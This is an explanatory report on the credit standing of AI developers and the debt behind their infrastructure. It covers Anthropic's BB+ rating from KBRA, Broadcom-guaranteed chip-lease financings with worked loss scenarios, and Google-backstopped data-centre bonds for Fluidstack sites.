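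S&P normally bases its financial ratios on about two past years, the current year and two forecast years, with most of the weight on the current and forecast years. Anthropic lost money in those past years and was much smaller than it is now, so its ratios depend almost entirely on the forecast.

Anthropic has so little debt that its starting rating would depend mostly on whether analysts called its business fair or weak. The table would start a fair business at BBB or BBB-, which is investment grade, and a weak one at BB+, which is junk.

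The judgement also affects how much Anthropic's cash helps, because S&P subtracts cash from debt for most companies but not for those with weak or vulnerable businesses. If all $321 billion of leases started on the same day and ran for ten years, with equal payments of about $32 billion a year, they would add about $225 billion to debt at 7% interest. To keep its debt-to-EBITDA ratio below 3, Anthropic would need annual EBITDA above $75 billion, or $43 billion after lease payments. Its third-quarter operating profit, excluding the donation charges, was $1.4 billion, equivalent to less than $6 billion a year.

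If S&P subtracted the $131 billion of cash in the first filing, EBITDA of about $31 billion would be enough. Adding back the lease payments alone would produce that much EBITDA, so Anthropic would only need to roughly break even after paying them. This calculation is crude because the leases will start at different times and Anthropic may have spent much of the cash by then. Still, it suggests that a one-grade difference in business risk could affect the rating more than tens of billions of dollars of profit.

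The liquidity test is the easy part of the assessment, and a short history hardly affects it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit in September, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). That was about twice its $70.7 billion of commitments for the following twelve months, so it could meet them even if customers paid it nothing.

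OpenAI would probably fail this test without new money. If it ends 2026 with about $32 billion and burns $40 billion in 2027, its ratio of cash to cash burn would be 0.8, well short of 1.2. These figures exclude any money raised since March and any unused credit lines, and OpenAI could pass the test with a large share sale. Until then, S&P would cap its rating at BB+ regardless of its business risk.

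### KBRA's rating

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of the three large agencies, gave Anthropic its first known credit rating in June 2026. The rating was BB+, one notch below investment grade, with a stable outlook. It became public only in October, when the Financial Times reported on documents the newspaper had obtained.

KBRA produced the rating for a $35 billion deal to finance chips for Anthropic's use. The chip supplier Broadcom backed most of the debt, but about $4.4 billion of junior debt exposed investors directly to Anthropic's credit risk, according to 许 in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. The junior debt yielded about 8.5%.

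Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income, its run-rate revenue for the first quarter and an internal forecast for the second. KBRA estimated free cash flow and EBITDA, which Anthropic did not provide, and used a risk score instead of a full financial model, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). A full model normally projects a company's accounts over several years under good and bad assumptions, which helps show when the company might run short of cash. That is probably the most useful information an agency could give a lender about a company with small debts and very large future bills.

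KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of convertible notes, worth up to $42 billion, that Anthropic could issue to Broadcom to cover rent on chips. The agreement for those notes was already in force when KBRA issued its rating. It took effect on 31 March, according to exhibits to Anthropic's filing reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The terms would surely matter to anyone lending part of the $4.4 billion, because the notes could add up to $42 billion to what Anthropic owes.

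KBRA had difficulty assessing Anthropic both because the company was young and because it had disclosed little. Anthropic's age doesn't explain why it left out its EBITDA and contract terms, since a company that can report its revenue and operating income can also calculate its EBITDA, and it knows the terms of its own contracts. Disclosure can improve in a day, as it did when Anthropic filed its accounts in October.

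Outsiders can check only one of Anthropic's forecasts, and it was slightly low. Anthropic told KBRA to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, and the actual figure was almost $11.6 billion. That is mildly encouraging, though a forecast made in the middle of a quarter, or close to its end, is a weak test of forecasting ability.

### From the bankers' campaign to the bond managers' forecast

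KBRA's opinion carries less weight with bond buyers than those of the large agencies, so Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs turned to the latter. On 8 September the Financial Times reported that the two banks were lobbying for investment-grade ratings for Anthropic and OpenAI once the two companies had listed their shares, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. 界面新闻's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级* (2026) reported that the banks lobbied S&P, Moody's and Fitch. They wanted a BBB- rating, which S&P gives the software company Oracle, according to 鲍's *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*.

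Both banks stood to gain from a favourable answer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists them as underwriters on its cover, and Morgan Stanley also leads Anthropic's credit line. An investment-grade rating would let the company sell far more bonds, and banks earn fees for arranging bond sales.

The agencies have a conflict of interest too, because they earn most of their rating fees from the companies that issue the debt. GlobalCapital compares the pressure on them to the pressure they faced before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to securities backed by bad mortgages. But it notes that this time commentators have discussed the risks of AI spending at length, so the agencies couldn't claim later that nobody had warned them.

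S&P's analysts, at least, sounded wary. A week before the campaign became public, they wrote that each time they looked closely at the sector, they found spending rising faster than they had expected and financing becoming "more complicated and less transparent", as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The investment firm Blackstone, one of Anthropic's largest lenders, had expected Anthropic to earn an investment-grade rating, but by late October it had told investors that the company could get a junk rating after its share sale, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Blackstone expected a rating towards the top of the junk range, 第一财经's *AI巨头，或获垃圾级评级* (2026) reported.

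Blackstone was leading $18 billion of junior debt for another chip deal and planned to keep half and sell the rest to other investors, according to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A seller usually wants the borrower to look safe, so Blackstone's warning is more convincing than a rival's would be. Blackstone may also have issued the warning so that buyers couldn't complain later that it had promised too much.

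On 23 November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, The Wall Street Journal reported that managers of large bond funds expected Anthropic to receive a rating in the BB range. Radar Digital noted that none of the three large agencies had issued a definitive rating. By early December, none of them seems to have publicly rated Anthropic or OpenAI. They may have given private opinions, which companies can request before selling bonds, and the press did not report KBRA's own rating for about four months.

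KBRA reached its BB+ rating in June using few figures. In October and November, investors who could read hundreds of pages of accounts and contracts expected about the same rating, or a slightly lower one, so missing information doesn't seem to have been the main thing keeping Anthropic below investment grade. The comparison isn't perfect, because conditions had also changed. Hughes (2026) noted in *Anthropic's $100 billion bet is the only market that matters now* that yields on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.5% in June to 5% in late October.

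### Does Anthropic deserve investment grade?

Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bond portfolios at Impax Asset Management, thinks Anthropic's balance sheet supports an investment-grade rating at its current level of debt. The company has plenty of cash and little debt. Mowshowitz says it has used up remarkably little of its investors' money.

But Trzcinka also thinks the final rating will depend on how the agencies judge Anthropic's committed payments, short operating history and circular relationships with suppliers, some of which lend to it or own its shares. Lenders can rely on Anthropic's current cash for a one-year loan but not for a ten-year loan, because its commitments are largest between 2028 and 2030, and much of that cash may be gone by then.

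Anthropic's margins have improved, but not for long enough to show that they will stay that way. Its computing costs fell relative to its revenue, from more than twice as much in early 2025 to less than half in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hetzscholdt. GlobalCapital reports that sceptics doubt Anthropic and OpenAI can break even, because their computing costs are rising about as fast as their revenue. For Anthropic that was wrong at least until the summer, but the third quarter gives the sceptics some support, since expensive short-term computing helped push the company back into an operating loss.

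Another factor is the equity cushion, the amount by which a company's value could fall before its lenders lost anything. 鲍 says it may give the agencies some margin of safety. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.10 trillion at $83 a share, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

A company with a high share price can sell new shares to repay its lenders, so GlobalCapital is a little too strict in saying that repaying debt requires free cash flow. To raise $100 billion at a valuation of $1.10 trillion, Anthropic would have to give new shareholders about 8% of the company. If its shares had fallen by 80%, it would have to give them about 31%, and it might not find enough buyers. Anthropic would be most likely to need the money after AI had disappointed investors, when its shares would also be cheapest. Its market value therefore gives lenders some protection, but much less than $1.10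 trillion would suggest.

The main argument against lending to the company is the size of its spending commitments. Radar Digital quotes Craig Manchuck, a manager at Osterweis Capital Management, asking how anyone could price the debt of a company that had promised to spend $900 billion over two years. Radar Digital replies that the spending is spread over a far longer period. If the payments after the first year are even, the commitments for the next two years come to about $190 billion. That is still well above two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Manchuck's question still makes sense.

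The contracts with conditions or termination rights don't help much, since they made up only $186.2 billion, or about a fifth of the total, in the final prospectus, according to Radar Digital.

GlobalCapital is also concerned about competition. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI offer cheaper models, and Anthropic has little else to sell if customers switch. Hughes makes a similar point by comparing Anthropic with SpaceX, whose rocket business and profitable satellite internet service fund its AI projects. According to Hetzscholdt, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the previous year. Losing one of them would hardly matter, but because they all buy much the same product, a better or cheaper model could tempt thousands to leave at once.

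A short financial record makes each of these arguments harder to settle. But the agencies give more weight to their forecasts than to past results, and they don't require a long history for its own sake. A few more profitable quarters would help Anthropic, as would longer customer contracts, which would make its revenue easier to predict.

BB+ looks somewhat more likely than BBB-, because the arguments for investment grade are mostly about Anthropic's condition now, and a bond buyer has to think about 2030.

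### What the line changes

Insurers can usually buy some junk bonds, but regulators make this expensive by requiring them to hold more capital against possible losses on riskier bonds. For an American life insurer, the requirement on a $100 million holding is about $2.2 million for a bond rated BBB-, $3.2 million for BB+ and $4.5 million for BB, before adjustments for the size and variety of the portfolio. Many states also limit junk bonds to about a fifth of an insurer's assets.

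Pension funds more often set their own limits in their instructions to investment managers. Some prohibit junk bonds, and others allow only a small share. Funds that track an investment-grade index have to follow its rules on which bonds qualify. Bloomberg's main US bond index uses the middle rating when all three large agencies have rated a bond, so at least two of them must rate it investment grade, and ratings from KBRA don't count.

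The difference in size between the investment-grade and junk bond markets may matter more to Anthropic than the difference in interest rates. Radar Digital puts the investment-grade corporate bond market at $8.6 trillion, while the American junk bond market is about $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion, the debt would equal a little over 1% of the investment-grade market but almost 7% of the junk market. Most funds limit how much they lend to any one company, so a junk-rated Anthropic might struggle to borrow that much at a reasonable rate.

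In September, Anthropic arranged a five-year bank credit line of up to $15 billion, compared with about $3 billion under its previous arrangement. According to 董, the banks will give up certain guarantees and their claim on collateral if at least two of the three large rating agencies rate the company investment grade. Radar Digital adds that this release is subject to conditions and that some restrictions on the company may also be lifted.

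The interest rate on the credit line depends on the rating too. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an A rating and 1.25 points above it with BBB-. If it borrowed the full $15 billion, the difference would be $75 million a year, which is tiny compared with its computing bill.

The release of the collateral is probably worth more. The banks would lose their first claim on those assets, so holders of ordinary Anthropic bonds could expect to recover more after a default. An investment-grade rating would therefore make the bonds slightly safer as well as easier to sell.

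## How do chip suppliers' guarantees make loans cheaper?

In June 2026 investors agreed to lend $30 billion to buy chips for Anthropic, most of it at 5.75% interest, even though the only agency known to have rated the company had graded it junk. They agreed because Broadcom, which sells the chips, promised to cover nearly all their losses if Anthropic stopped paying. In the break-even formula, Broadcom's promise reduced the lenders' loss in a default, L, to almost nothing, without changing Anthropic's chance of default, p.

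### The June 2026 deal, step by step

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google developed with Broadcom for AI work. Broadcom sells them in racks, which are cabinets that hold the chips and the equipment connecting them. Anthropic wanted enough racks to use more than a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The racks cost roughly $35 billion.

Anthropic committed to leasing the racks for five years instead of buying them. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for this one transaction, borrowed the purchase price from investors and uses it to buy the racks, which it rents to Anthropic. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans. The investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with its rival Blackstone and several global banks (Apollo, 2026).

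The lenders pay out the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, according to Epoch AI. The amount they have at stake is therefore never much more than the value of the equipment they could seize. They expected to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The lease also helps the lenders if Anthropic goes bankrupt. American law generally requires a bankrupt company to either keep making its lease payments or return the equipment, so the SPV's lenders don't have to share the racks with Anthropic's other creditors, such as the cloud companies to which it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars.

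Epoch AI divides the debt into three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | First |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | First |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Ten-year government bonds yielded about 4.5% in June. If the A1 rate followed them, it would have been about 5.5%, only slightly lower than the A2 rate.

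Published amounts for this deal differ slightly. The companies rounded the total to $35 billion, and reports of KBRA's rating put the junior layer at $4.4 billion. Five days before the announcement, *Broadcom’s $25 Billion Anthropic Guarantee and AI Chip Surge* (2026) gave a total of $36 billion, with a guarantee of $25 billion. Those were probably the terms the parties were discussing before they signed.

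The most reliable figure for the guarantee comes from Broadcom's quarterly report of 9 June, which puts Broadcom's maximum exposure at $29 billion. The report refers to Anthropic only as "a customer", but Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Broadcom's press release on the same financing names Anthropic.

Broadcom's limit is $1 billion lower than the debt it supports, probably because the payments are staged. Its exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, so Anthropic should have paid off part of the debt on the first racks by the time the last ones arrive.

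### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease and pay the rent itself, or it can have the racks sold. If a sale doesn't raise enough to repay the senior debt, Broadcom pays the rest, up to its limit.

Suppose Anthropic defaults with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, and the racks sell for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. The senior lenders, who are owed $30 billion, take all of it, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $16.2 billion. The junior lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for 95% of the debt instead, the sale repays the senior lenders in full and Broadcom pays nothing. The junior lenders get what remains, about $2.8 billion of the $4.5 billion they lent.

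| Sale price as a share of the debt | Proceeds | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 40% | $13.8 billion | $16.2 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| 70% | $24.2 billion | $5.9 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| 87% | $30 billion | $0 | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| 95% | $32.8 billion | $0 | $0 | $1.7 billion |

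The senior lenders lose money only if the racks turn out to be almost worthless or if Broadcom can't pay. They have in effect lent to Broadcom, with the racks as extra security. The junior lenders are in a much worse position, because they lose everything if the racks sell for at least 13% less than the debt.

Broadcom's promise is valuable because the company could afford to keep it. Its operations produced $10.5 billion of cash in the three months to 3 May 2026. At that rate, a payment of $16.2 billion would use less than five months of cash flow. Its software business, which brings in about a third of its revenue, would probably keep earning money even if demand for AI chips fell.

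Broadcom can probably also get more for the racks than a bank could, because it already deals with the few companies that might want them. A bank that repossessed thousands of TPUs would have to look for a buyer. Broadcom could take over the lease and find another tenant. The guarantee may therefore cost Broadcom less than it would cost an insurer or a bank.

However, Broadcom also makes the new chips that reduce the value of the old ones. If Anthropic defaults, a guarantee shifts part of that loss from the owners of the old racks to Broadcom.

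### How much does the guarantee save?

The junior debt costs 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 debt. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year while the full amount is outstanding, and less as Anthropic pays it down.

Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on what Broadcom's guarantee is worth to investors. The gap also reflects the A2 lenders' right to be paid before the junior lenders. Because of that right, the A2 lenders would have accepted less than 8.5% even without the guarantee.

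The break-even formula can show roughly how much of the gap comes from the guarantee. This estimate assumes that the safe rate is 4.5% and that lenders expect the racks to sell for 40% of the debt after a default. The junior lenders would then lose everything, so their 8.5% rate breaks even if Anthropic's yearly chance of default is about 3.7%. Without Broadcom's guarantee, the senior lenders would lose $16.2 billion of their $30 billion, or 54%, and would need about 6.6% at the same chance of default. They accept 5.75%, so the guarantee is worth about 0.9 points, or about $210 million a year on the A2 debt.

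| Expected sale price as a share of the debt | A2 rate without the guarantee | Yearly saving on $24 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 6.6% | about $210 million |
| 20% | 7.6% | about $430 million |
| 0% | 8.5% | $660 million |

The guarantee is worth more if lenders expect the racks to sell for less. The figures are only a guide, because this calculation assumes the whole spread pays for expected losses, while lenders also charge for uncertainty.

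The guarantee could be worth more than the upper bound of $660 million a year. Investors accepted 8.5% on $4.5 billion of unsupported debt, but without Broadcom the SPV would have had to sell $34.5 billion of it, almost eight times as much. Some investors might have demanded much more than 8.5% or refused to lend at all.

Access to more lenders may well have been the larger benefit. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Broadcom's support let the senior layers of the debt get investment-grade ratings. Insurers and bond funds whose rules restrict junk debt could then lend far more for Anthropic's chips than to Anthropic itself.

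Investors in the $4.5 billion of junior debt took a risk on a company with very few years of accounts. The chips were their only protection, and Anthropic had not yet published a prospectus. A short record therefore didn't make lending impossible, but it probably limited how much investors would lend at 8.5%. We can't tell from the deal what that limit was.

### Why chips are uncertain collateral

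Aircraft makers have long given lenders similar promises about the resale value of their planes. But a plane can fly for 25 years, and lenders have decades of resale prices to look at. The evidence on AI chips covers a few years and is mostly about one manufacturer, Nvidia.

Rental rates for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 70% between early 2024 and March 2026, or roughly 45% a year, despite a partial recovery in the last few months, according to data Vested Finance collected. The early price came from a severe shortage, so the fall probably overstates how fast chips lose value in normal times. The recovery is another reason to treat the figure with caution, because an old chip can gain value when demand grows faster than supply.

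A chip's resale price depends on the rent the chip can still earn. Even if rental rates stay the same, the price falls as the chip ages because it has fewer years of rent left.

A loan with equal yearly payments behaves in much the same way. Suppose a chip earns a steady rent for five years and is then worthless. Its value falls as fast as the balance of a five-year loan for its full price, provided the buyer and the lender use the same interest rate, so the lender could recover the full balance at any point by selling the chip. A chip that lasts longer than five years is worth more than the debt, which gives the lender some protection. If rents fall, the chip is soon worth less than the debt.

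The table applies this to $34.5 billion of racks, assuming that they all arrive at once and that Anthropic repays the debt in five equal yearly payments at 6% interest. Both rates of decline are invented:

| Years after delivery | Debt left | Racks' value if it falls 20% a year | Racks' value if it falls 40% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $27.6 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $22.1 billion | $12.4 billion |
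| 3 | $15.0 billion | $17.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $14.1 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the racks lose 20% of their value a year, they are worth almost as much as the debt from the start and more than the debt later. If they lose 40% a year, which is still slower than the fall in H100 rents, the gap between the debt and their value is largest after about two years, at $9.5 billion. If the junior layer still made up 13% of the debt then, it would absorb almost $3 billion of that gap, and Broadcom would pay about $6.6 billion.

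That is much less than the $29 billion maximum, or the $16.2 billion in the earlier example. The racks' price would have to collapse soon after delivery for them to sell for only 40% of the full balance. This could happen, but Broadcom has a good chance of losing much less than its limit even if Anthropic defaults.

Companies that own a lot of AI equipment disagree about how long it lasts. From the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of change in AI. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years that January. These accounting assumptions are about how long the owner will use the equipment, so they are weak evidence of what someone else would pay for it.

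TPUs are probably harder to resell than Nvidia's chips. For years, customers could only rent them from Google's cloud service, so there is little history of second-hand sales. A buyer needs software written for TPUs and a building with enough power and cooling. The racks in the June deal are also in data centres that Anthropic rents under separate contracts. If Anthropic stopped paying for the racks, it might well stop paying for the buildings too, and a buyer would have to take over the space or move the equipment.

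The resale price of the racks would depend heavily on why Anthropic had defaulted. If a rival had taken its customers with a better model, that rival would need more computing power, and the racks might sell for close to the amount owed. If customers had lost interest in AI generally, a risk that doesn't depend on Anthropic's age, every developer would have too many chips at once.

A guarantee from a chip supplier moves this risk from the lenders to the supplier without removing it. In a slump, Broadcom would have to pay out just as its own chip sales were falling.

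### The $63 billion deal of October 2026

Broadcom (2026) announced the June deal as the first under a platform, or standard arrangement, for more than 20 gigawatts of computing. At that deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost somewhat less than $700 billion.

Dina reported that Broadcom was discussing a second deal with lenders by August. It would have raised $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt for Anthropic and other companies. At the start of October, The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) still described a deal for several companies, but with a lower total of $60 billion.

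The final deal, on 26 October, was worth $63 billion and was for Anthropic alone. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a structure largely the same as the one used in June. A new SPV borrows the money, buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior debt, and Blackstone has committed to part of the junior debt. Apollo, which joined the August talks, is not among the lead lenders.

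The announcement gives neither the interest rates nor the size of each layer. According to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the senior debt was about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. That leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt. The Wall Street Journal's figures, as reported in 董 (2026), *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, are about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, half of it from Blackstone. These add up to $60 billion, $3 billion less than the total.

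Broadcom calls its promise "residual value support". If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease payments and the amount the racks sell for, according to 董's summary of Bloomberg's report on a Broadcom filing. Broadcom considers a payout unlikely.

This formula may explain why the published figures differ. If the outstanding lease amount peaks at $60 billion, 72.5% of it is exactly $43.5 billion, the figure Reuters gave for the senior debt. The official announcement says Broadcom's support equals the senior debt, and 김 (2026), in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다*, gives a maximum of $43 billion. So the lease amount may well be about $60 billion, and the other $3 billion of borrowing might cover fees or interest before the racks arrive, though none of these sources confirms this.

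Suppose Anthropic defaults when it still owes $60 billion under the lease, and the racks sell for $24 billion. Broadcom pays $19.5 billion, which brings the total to the guaranteed $43.5 billion and repays the senior lenders in full. If Anthropic defaults later, when it owes $40 billion, the guaranteed amount is $29 billion. The racks would be older by then, and if they sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay $17 billion.

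The main difference from June is how much of the debt has no support:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total debt | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt, with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt, without it | $4.5 billion | about $19.5 billion |
| Junior share of the total | 13% | 31% |
| Sale price at which junior lenders start to recover money | 87% of the debt | 69% of the debt |

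Broadcom supports a smaller share of the October debt, and investors would have to buy more than four times as much unsupported debt as in June. But junior lenders are a little better protected in the October deal, because a smaller share of the debt is repaid before theirs. If the racks sold for 80% of the total debt, junior lenders would recover about a third of their money in the October deal and nothing in the June one.

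Together, the two guarantees could reach about $72.5 billion, compared with the $66.7 billion that Broadcom itself owed in May. According to KSL, Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes a separate arrangement, in which Broadcom may lend to Anthropic directly through convertible notes.

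### How the banks nearly withdrew

The October deal, codenamed Project North Star, almost collapsed. Some of the banks considered leaving in the weeks before the announcement, according to The Wall Street Journal's report of 27 October, which 董 relays. Interest rates had risen, AI lending looked riskier, and the banks thought the deal paid them too little for the risk.

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, negotiated with the banks' executives over the final weekend. He agreed to a higher interest rate on the loans and promised the banks stronger protection against losses, and they stayed in the deal. The SPV pays its interest out of Anthropic's rent, so Anthropic probably bears the extra interest unless Broadcom compensated it, for example by charging less for the chips.

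Most of the banks' reasons had little to do with Anthropic's age. Yields on ten-year government bonds had risen by about half a percentage point since June, which would have made almost any new loan more expensive. Investors had also already bought a lot of AI debt. Bloomberg counted more than $455 billion of AI financing worldwide in 2026, and many banks were still trying to sell loans they had promised earlier. Some had sold these loans at a discount to make room for new lending.

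Even much smaller deals were struggling to find buyers. Morgan Stanley was trying to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City, and few investors were interested even after it roughly doubled the yield. As Stiglitz and Weiss would have expected, offering a higher yield doesn't always attract more lenders, although in this case investors may simply have owned enough AI debt already.

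The June deal may still have been adding to this glut. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo had not finished selling its share of the debt to other investors, but an Apollo spokesperson said it had sold all of it.

According to Bloomberg, the October banks also plan to pass on some of their loans by selling investors about $21 billion of investment-grade bonds backed by roughly half of the senior debt. The sale could come as early as the first quarter of 2027, and the principal would be repaid in instalments over about five years.

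Until then, the banks carry the risk that interest rates will rise, because they have promised a maximum rate on the loans. Suppose that maximum is 6.5% and bond buyers want 7.5% by the time of the sale. A five-year bond with equal yearly payments would then sell for about 97.4% of its face value, and the banks would lose about $550 million on $21 billion. Some banks might keep the loans rather than take that loss, which would leave them with less money to lend for the next set of chips.

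## How are data centres financed on the strength of other companies' credit?

Anthropic rents both its chips and the buildings that house them. Data-centre developers borrow to put up those buildings, and their lenders mostly rely on a richer company's promise, such as Google's, to cover the rent. OpenAI's data centres are financed in a similar way, with Oracle or Nvidia in Google's place.

### How project finance works

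To build a data centre, a developer usually sets up a separate project company. Like the SPVs that buy Anthropic's chips, this company borrows most of the cost and repays the loan from the tenant's rent, but the rent starts only once the building opens. This is called project finance. If the project fails, lenders can seize the building but generally can't claim the developer's other assets, so they care a lot about who has promised to pay the rent and for how long.

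A tenant with weak credit makes a data centre's loan smaller as well as more expensive, because a higher interest rate reduces how much the developer can borrow against the same rent. Suppose a data centre will bring in $110 million a year after running costs, under a 15-year lease. Lenders want that income to be at least 15% higher than the yearly loan payments, so the payments can't exceed about $96 million. Over the 15 years, they would repay a loan of $929 million at 6% interest, but only $819 million at 8%. If the building costs $1 billion, the higher rate raises the amount the developer has to put in from $71 million to $181 million.

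### Five sites for Anthropic

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for Anthropic, by Epoch AI's count. All five will rent the buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company that started in 2017 and will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover at least part of the rent at each site if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Interest rate | Bond sale |
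| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | 7.75% | October 2025 |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher Mining | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | 7.125% | November 2025 |
| Abernathy, Texas | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | 7.25% | December 2025 |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | 6.192% | April 2026 |
| Meridian Arc, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | 6.25% | April 2026 |

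The interest rates come from TeraWulf (2025), Hut 8 (2026) and Cahill (2025, 2026), the law firm that worked on the Abernathy and Meridian Arc bonds. The Barber Lake rate comes from Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025) and applies to the first $1.4 billion.

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 all mined bitcoin before they built AI data centres. They already had sites with large power connections, which are slow to obtain, but they had no long history as landlords.

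### What happens at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack stops paying

In August 2025 Fluidstack signed ten-year leases for three buildings at Lake Mariner, with the option to extend them by up to ten more years. The rent for the first ten years comes to about $6.7 billion, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), and rent on each building starts when TeraWulf finishes it. Two months later, TeraWulf's project company sold $3.2 billion of bonds, and TeraWulf itself promised to provide any extra money the project company needs to finish the buildings.

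Google agreed to support $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, which is the same as the amount of the bonds but less than half of the total rent. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the support contract for two of the three buildings. If Fluidstack misses its rent or becomes insolvent, Google has 30 days to check the default and decide what to do:

- During the first six years of the lease, Google has to take over as tenant and pay the overdue rent, provided the building is at least half full of equipment.
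- After six years, or if the building is less than half equipped, Google can instead pay a termination fee and leave. A schedule in the contract caps the fee, which goes into an account set up with the project's lenders.
- If Fluidstack has missed payments but isn't insolvent, Google can pay the missing rent and put off its decision.

If Google pays the termination fee, it gets a share of the project company. A $1 billion fee on a site that cost $4 billion to develop would give it 25%.

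TeraWulf's shareholders paid for Google's guarantee. Google received warrants, which gave it the right to buy about 73.5 million new TeraWulf shares at one cent each. TeraWulf (2025) put Google's potential stake at 14%. In late October 2025 TeraWulf was worth $5.25 billion, according to *Terawulf completes $3.2 billion senior secured notes offering for data center expansion* (2025), so the warrants were worth at least $700 million, more than a fifth of the sum Google had guaranteed. The warrants were probably worth much less when Google agreed to the deal, because TeraWulf's share price had risen by nearly 400% in six months.

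Spread over ten years, $700 million is a little over 2% of the guaranteed amount each year, so borrowing cost TeraWulf more than the 7.75% interest rate alone.

### Why lenders still charged 7.75%

Before the sale, one junk-bond investor expected a rate of around 6%, Octus reported. The actual rate was about 1.75 percentage points higher, which costs the project company an extra $56 million a year on the full amount borrowed.

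Google's support starts only when the lease does, so for the first months bondholders were relying on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. If construction runs too far behind schedule, Fluidstack may have the right to cancel the lease, and Google would owe nothing, according to a copy of TeraWulf's risk disclosures in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Google pledged its warrants to buy TeraWulf shares to the bondholders for the construction period, but they are poor protection because the shares would probably fall sharply if TeraWulf couldn't finish its main project.

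The bonds also come due in October 2030, long before the ten-year leases end. If the project company repaid the debt like a ten-year loan with equal yearly payments, and had made four payments by then, it would still owe about $2.2 billion and would have to borrow again to repay it. The new lenders would have about two years before Google could pay a capped fee instead of taking over the lease.

The rent looks sufficient to cover the loan payments. TeraWulf expects to keep about 85% of the rent from the first two buildings after running costs. If it keeps the same share across all three, the site would bring in an average of about $570 million a year after those costs, compared with loan payments of about $472 million a year on the same ten-year schedule.

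Moody's and Fitch rated the bonds Ba2 and BB, two notches below investment grade. *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing* lists construction, dependence on very few tenants and experience in the sector among the risks Moody's examined. Investors still ordered more than $10 billion of the bonds, according to Bloomberg's *'Google Backstop' Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). This demand suggests that TeraWulf could have paid slightly less interest, although investors often ask for more of a popular bond than they expect to get.

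River Bend shows how much the terms matter. S&P and Fitch both rate Hut 8's bonds BBB-, which is investment grade, even though the company hadn't finished the building either. Google's support there covers all the lease payments, according to King & Spalding, a law firm. The rent will repay the debt over 16.5 years, so Hut 8 won't have to borrow again to pay it off. On these terms, lenders provided 95% of the project's cost, a record for this kind of bond, according to Milbank (2026).

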